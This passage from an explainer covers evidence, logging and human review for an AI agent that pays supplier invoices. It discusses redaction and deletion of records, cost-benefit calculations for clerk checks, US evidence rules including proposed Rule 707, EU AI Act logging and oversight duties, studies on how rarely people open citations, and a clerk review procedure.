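| Redaction | Everything outside the hidden areas | Proof that the hidden areas contain nothing relevant |
| Keeping only a crop | The words or amount in the crop | The context and all claims of absence |
| Sealed storage | Everything, if a keyholder opens it | Quick access, and everything if the key is lost |
| Deletion on a set date | Everything until that date | Almost everything afterwards |

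Redaction changes the file, so the redacted copy no longer matches the original hash. To prepare for this, the company can divide each page into 64 strips before hashing and combine the strips' hashes in a tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. An auditor who receives one strip and six other hashes from the tree can confirm that the strip belongs to the original page without seeing the rest. Each strip needs to be hashed with a secret random number, since someone could otherwise guess the contents of a nearly blank one. The auditor's check shows that the visible part is genuine, but a hidden strip could still contain a credit note.

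A crop around the invoice total keeps only about 0.15% of the five scanned pages, which is enough to check the amount but not to find a second total elsewhere. Crops are useful for everyday reviews, provided the full scan still exists.

Sealed storage keeps the most evidence. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its log and can disclose single events, so an auditor could see the payment list without seeing the next supplier's account. The auditor should choose which events to open, because the company could otherwise leave out a duplicate payment. An outside keyholder should also have a copy of the keys and log each use, so that the company cannot read the files unnoticed or block an audit by losing its own copy.

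Deletion is the only one of these measures that protects people if the storage and the keys both leak. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted contents of old entries but leaves their hashes, and adds each deletion to the log. An auditor can still verify the chain and see what the system decided. The company has to destroy the secret random numbers too, or someone who obtained them could test guesses against the remaining hashes.

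The deletion date should depend on which disputes are still possible. Screens that support no claim can be deleted once the bank statement has confirmed the payment and the period for returned transfers has passed. The scan and the cited screens should be kept until the time limits for tax audits and legal claims expire, or longer if a law such as the EU's logging duty for high-risk AI systems requires it. While a dispute is pending, everything connected with that invoice should be kept.

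After the scan is deleted, the record still shows that a clerk read €18,460.00 and that the claim passed Rule 4, but a new reviewer can't repeat that reading. If someone then challenges the amount and no paper original or other copy survives, the reviewer has to return "undecidable" and name the deleted scan as the missing record.

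## Matching the proof to the use and to the human reviewer

Rules 4 to 10 require a clerk, two machine readers, a bank statement and sometimes a telephone call to verify a single payment. An employee who asks the same agent to summarise a contract before a meeting needs far less proof, and a lawyer who wants to show the invoice to a judge may need more.

### How costly and how final an error is

A check is worth making if it saves more than it costs:

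p × d × L > c.

Here p is the probability that the claim is wrong, d is the share of errors the check catches, c is the cost of the check, and L is the loss left after the company corrects what it can. If the company overpays a regular supplier by €180, it can deduct the money from the next invoice, so L is little more than the cost of the time this takes. If it pays €18,460 to a fraudster, L is probably close to the full amount.

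Suppose a clerk costs €36 an hour and catches nine errors in ten, so a half-minute check costs €0.30. A wrong sentence in a private summary might waste €5 of the reader's time. Even if one sentence in 20 is wrong, checking a sentence saves only 0.05 × 0.9 × €5, or about €0.23, which is less than the check costs. For the invoice, suppose 0.2% of amounts are still wrong after the software checks, and a wrong amount costs the company 10% of the invoice on average. Checking the €18,460.00 then saves 0.002 × 0.9 × €1,846, or about €3.32, which is eleven times the cost of the check.

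The formula is less useful for a court exhibit, because a person's liberty may depend on the exhibit and the court sets the standard. The table lists a proposed level of proof for each use.

| Requirement | Private summary | Payment | Court exhibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved source | The file the agent read | The original scan and the portal screens | The same, with a copy in an outside archive |
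| Capture details | Whatever the software records by itself | All | All, with the chain of custody and an outside timestamp |
| Origin | Sender and file name | The supplier's account on file, or Rule 5 | A person who can certify where the file came from |
| Exact location | Page | Page and rectangle | Page and rectangle |
| Support | A quotation | The label and amount, matched by OCR | A person's reading of the whole passage |
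| Marked doubt | Yes | Yes, and any mark blocks the payment | Yes, with every reading kept |
| Completeness | A list of the pages read | Page count, and one debit per invoice | The same, with every related record, including unfavourable ones |
| Independent check | None | Different software, and a clerk for larger amounts | A person whom the other side can question |

The level of proof a claim needs depends on its use, which can change later. If an employee forwards a private contract summary to a customer who is deciding whether to end the contract, someone has to check the termination clause first. That person needs the file the agent read, so even a private summary should keep its source.

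### US rules on authentic machine output

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to show enough for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. For machine output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify records generated by an electronic process in writing instead of appearing as a witness. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device or file, which the person usually identifies by comparing hashes.

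Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that the two rules combine the test in Rule 901(b)(9) with an older certificate for business records. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* says that the certificate must give information, not just a conclusion, and that the other side must receive both the certificate and the evidence in advance. For the invoice, whoever runs the capture program could certify under Rule 902(13) how the program takes and saves screenshots of the bank portal. The same person could certify under Rule 902(14) that the scan given to the court has the same hash as the archived file. The capture record already contains most of the information these certificates need.

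Neither certificate guarantees that the contents are true. A draft committee note in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the threshold for authenticity is significantly lower than the one for reliability, and that certified output can still be challenged as wrong. Archivists draw the same distinction. For a plain transcription such as "Total due €18,460.00", the simplest solution is to show the court the scan and leave out the agent's claim, because jurors can read the text themselves.

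### Proposed Rule 707

Sometimes the agent's conclusion is itself the evidence, as when it reads a page too faint for most people to make out. An expert who relies on AI must show under Rule 702 that the method is reliable. That rule doesn't clearly apply to an employee who ran the program and merely repeats its answer.

Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version that the judiciary published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same statement from a witness would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output helps the judge or jury, is based on enough data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The proposal exempted the output of simple instruments such as thermometers.

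The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the proposed rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony and needs the same scrutiny. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association believe the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that some litigators warned that judges already accept AI evidence at face value.

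Opponents objected to the proposed rule for different reasons. The Justice Department wrote that existing rules already cover such evidence and that the proposal would create problems where there are few. The American Bar Association also called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). A witness quoted in U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched for cases in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert, and found none. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the wording would let in more unreliable evidence.

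The most practical objection comes from the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers. Its *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) warns that "machine-generated" could include security video, location data and the time stamps of digital banking transactions, which courts now routinely admit. A bank statement that settles a claim under Rule 9 might then need its own hearing.

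The committee's revised draft, from May 2026, replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. These changes address much of the complaint about scope but make the rule more expensive to satisfy. According to the law firm Proskauer, critics of the published version had already objected that the cost of experts would put poorer parties at a disadvantage.

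On 7 May, the committee decided not to publish this draft for comment but to consult technology experts first. Its report for the 3 and 4 June meeting of the Standing Committee, which supervises it, listed the rule for information only. Proskauer says the Standing Committee sent the rule back in June, but another firm, Baker Botts, says the advisory committee had not advanced the rule to that stage.

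The experts' meeting was planned for October. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes its purpose as deciding whether such rules are necessary at all. A later, undated report, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to a May estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

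Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, proposes a different solution in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so a clerk could repeat "the agent told me the invoice was paid" only under one of the exceptions. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that the existing exceptions are well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad.

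The committee's draft note is useful even without a rule, because it lists what a judge would probably want to know: whether anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, which records it keeps, what it deletes, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether outsiders have evaluated it. A company that has run the Rule 6 test on its own invoices can answer the validation question much better than one with only a vendor's benchmark score.

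The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected AI forgeries. A party alleging that an item is fabricated would first have to present evidence. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), only 15 of 931 judges had dealt with such a challenge. If a supplier produced its own copy of the invoice with a different total, the company could respond with the paper original and a timestamp from before the dispute.

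### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone goes to court, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that reads payslips to judge whether a person should get a loan is probably high-risk, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, while an agent that pays suppliers probably isn't.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Other articles require companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. A loan agent's log might therefore satisfy Article 12 without linking an income figure to a place on a payslip.

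Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The duties for listed uses such as credit decisions were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

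### How often people open a citation

Oversight works only if the reviewer looks at the source, and most people don't. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the links came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer.

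Participants checked a citation for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.77%, even though they only had to hover over it to see the web address. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations increased trust more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but the study can't show whether checking lowered their trust or distrust made them check.

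Ding and colleagues varied the citations but not the correctness of the answers, so they did not directly measure trust in wrong answers. However, random links raised trust, even though they are the same kind of fault as an attribution hallucination. A neat citation would probably also raise trust in a false total.

The data date from March 2024, but a newer study found similar behaviour. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, with hover and click rates of about 22% and 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with a system whose references were less accurate. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but the students rarely opened a source even though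 they had been told to judge accuracy.

If clerks opened 12% of the links at random and caught every error they saw, 88 of 100 wrong amounts would still get through. A link is therefore a poor way to present evidence to a reviewer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that presentation significantly affects whether people verify sources, but the best design is still unclear.

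Neither experiment placed a highlighted region of a scan beside the answer, so they don't show whether highlighting makes reviewers faster or more accurate. A company can test this on its own clerks by mixing 400 false claims with true ones, then showing half of each kind with a highlighted rectangle and half with only a page number. With about 200 false claims in each group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% of errors caught. Some claims should be false because of something outside the rectangle, such as a credit note on another page, since a highlight may stop people from looking further.

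### A review procedure

The safest design makes it impossible to approve a claim without looking at the source. If reviewers must type the amount without seeing the agent's answer, as in Rule 4, they also can't click "approve" out of habit.

Rule 11, version 1, applies to every claim that a person reviews. The screen shows the cited part of the page, including its label, with the full page one click away. For an amount, date or account number, the reviewer types what the image shows before the agent's answer appears. For any other claim, the screen shows the claim, its marks of doubt and its "does not establish" field beside the image. Clerks review every payment over €1,000, every value with a mark of doubt, and 25 other payments chosen at random each month. They also receive ten test claims a month whose answers the company already knows. The agent stops making payments after a duplicate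 payment, a payment to an account that is not in the supplier's file, a gap in its log, or a second wrong amount within 12 months among the randomly chosen payments.

The random payments add up to 300 a year. If 2% of the smaller amounts are wrong, the chance of finding at least two errors in a year is about 98%, provided the clerks catch every error in the sample. If only 0.2% are wrong, as assumed above, the agent has about a 12% chance of being stopped unnecessarily. The sample is too small to catch a sudden fault reliably. If an update makes 10% of amounts wrong, a sample of 25 payments has a 93% chance of including an error, but if the error rate rises to only 1%, the chance is 22%. Rule 6 therefore requires a new test after every change.

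The test claims measure how accurately the clerks review. After a year, 120 test claims are enough to estimate the clerks' accuracy to within about five percentage points, if it is near 90%. Clerks should know that test claims exist, and the payment software must never receive them.

The conditions for stopping the agent also depend on what the company can undo. A payment that never went out doesn't stop the agent, because the company can still make it. When the agent stops, staff should also hold any payments the portal still lists as "scheduled". Before the agent restarts, someone traces the payments the same fault could have affected, and the agent passes Rule 6 again.

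### Checking every invoice or only the larger ones

The €1,000 threshold in Rule 11 comes from an example with invented but plausible figures. The company pays 10,000 invoices a year:

| Invoice amount | Number | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €1,000 | 7,000 | €300 | €2.1 million |
| €1,000 to €10,000 | 2,500 | €3,000 | €7.5 million |
| Over €10,000 | 500 | €25,000 | €12.5 million |

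The other assumptions are the same as before. After the software checks, 0.2% of amounts are still wrong, and each wrong amount costs 10% of the invoice. A clerk's check costs €0.30 and catches 90% of errors.

| Invoices a clerk checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €4,420 | €4,420 |
| Over €10,000 | €150 | €2,170 | €2,320 |
| Over €1,000 | €900 | €820 | €1,720 |
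| All | €3,000 | €442 | €3,442 |

Checking every invoice costs twice as much as checking those over €1,000. The break-even point is €0.30 / (0.002 × 0.9 × 0.10), or about €1,667. The 300 random checks add €90. Rule 4 requires a second reader for every amount, so the company would have to amend it to let the OCR software from Rule 8 act as that reader for smaller invoices.

The result depends heavily on the software checks. If the company had none and 2% of amounts were wrong, the break-even point would fall to about €167. Checking every invoice would then cost €7,420, compared with €9,100 for checking only those over €1,000. A company should therefore measure the error rate that remains after its software checks before it sets a threshold.

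A fraudster who knows the threshold can also keep invoices below it so that no person looks at them, so Rule 5 should apply to every changed bank account, whatever the amount. A ten-minute call costs €6. If one change in 100 is fraudulent, the call always exposes the fraud, and the money would otherwise be lost, the call pays for itself on invoices of €600 or more. It's worth making for smaller invoices too, because later payments to the supplier would go to the same account.

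### Whether full provenance costs more than it saves

A sceptical finance director could object that hashes, timestamps, logs and monthly comparisons cost more than the errors they prevent, and for this company that is partly right. With a 2% error rate and no checks, wrong amounts would cost €44,200 a year. Comparing two machine readings and having clerks check the larger invoices reduces that to €1,720, before the cost of the software. These checks need only the scan, the rectangle and a second reader, so they would work equally well without a hash chain or an outside archive.

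The rest of the system needs a different justification. Suppose it costs €30,000 to build and lasts three years, storage and timestamps cost €1,000 a year, and the monthly comparison takes four hours. The total is about €12,700 a year, or €1.27 per invoice. To break even, the system would have to prevent or recover one loss of €18,460 about every 17 months. Duplicate payments, tax disputes or a faulty scanner could cause such losses, but many companies won't have a good estimate of how often. A firm with 500 invoices a year would pay about €25 per invoice for the same system, which is hard to justify unless a software vendor spreads the cost over many customers.

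A cheaper version saves only the original scans, the portal screens and the model's raw output, with their hashes and a daily timestamp, because nobody can recreate these later. If this part costs €6,000 to build, spread over three years, and €1,000 a year to run, it comes to €3,000 a year, and one recovered loss of €18,460 would pay for about six years. If a dispute arises, staff can add rectangles, confirm the supplier's identity or have a second person read the page, as long as the sources still exist. The checks before a payment are still needed, because an archive can only help prove afterwards that money went to the wrong account.
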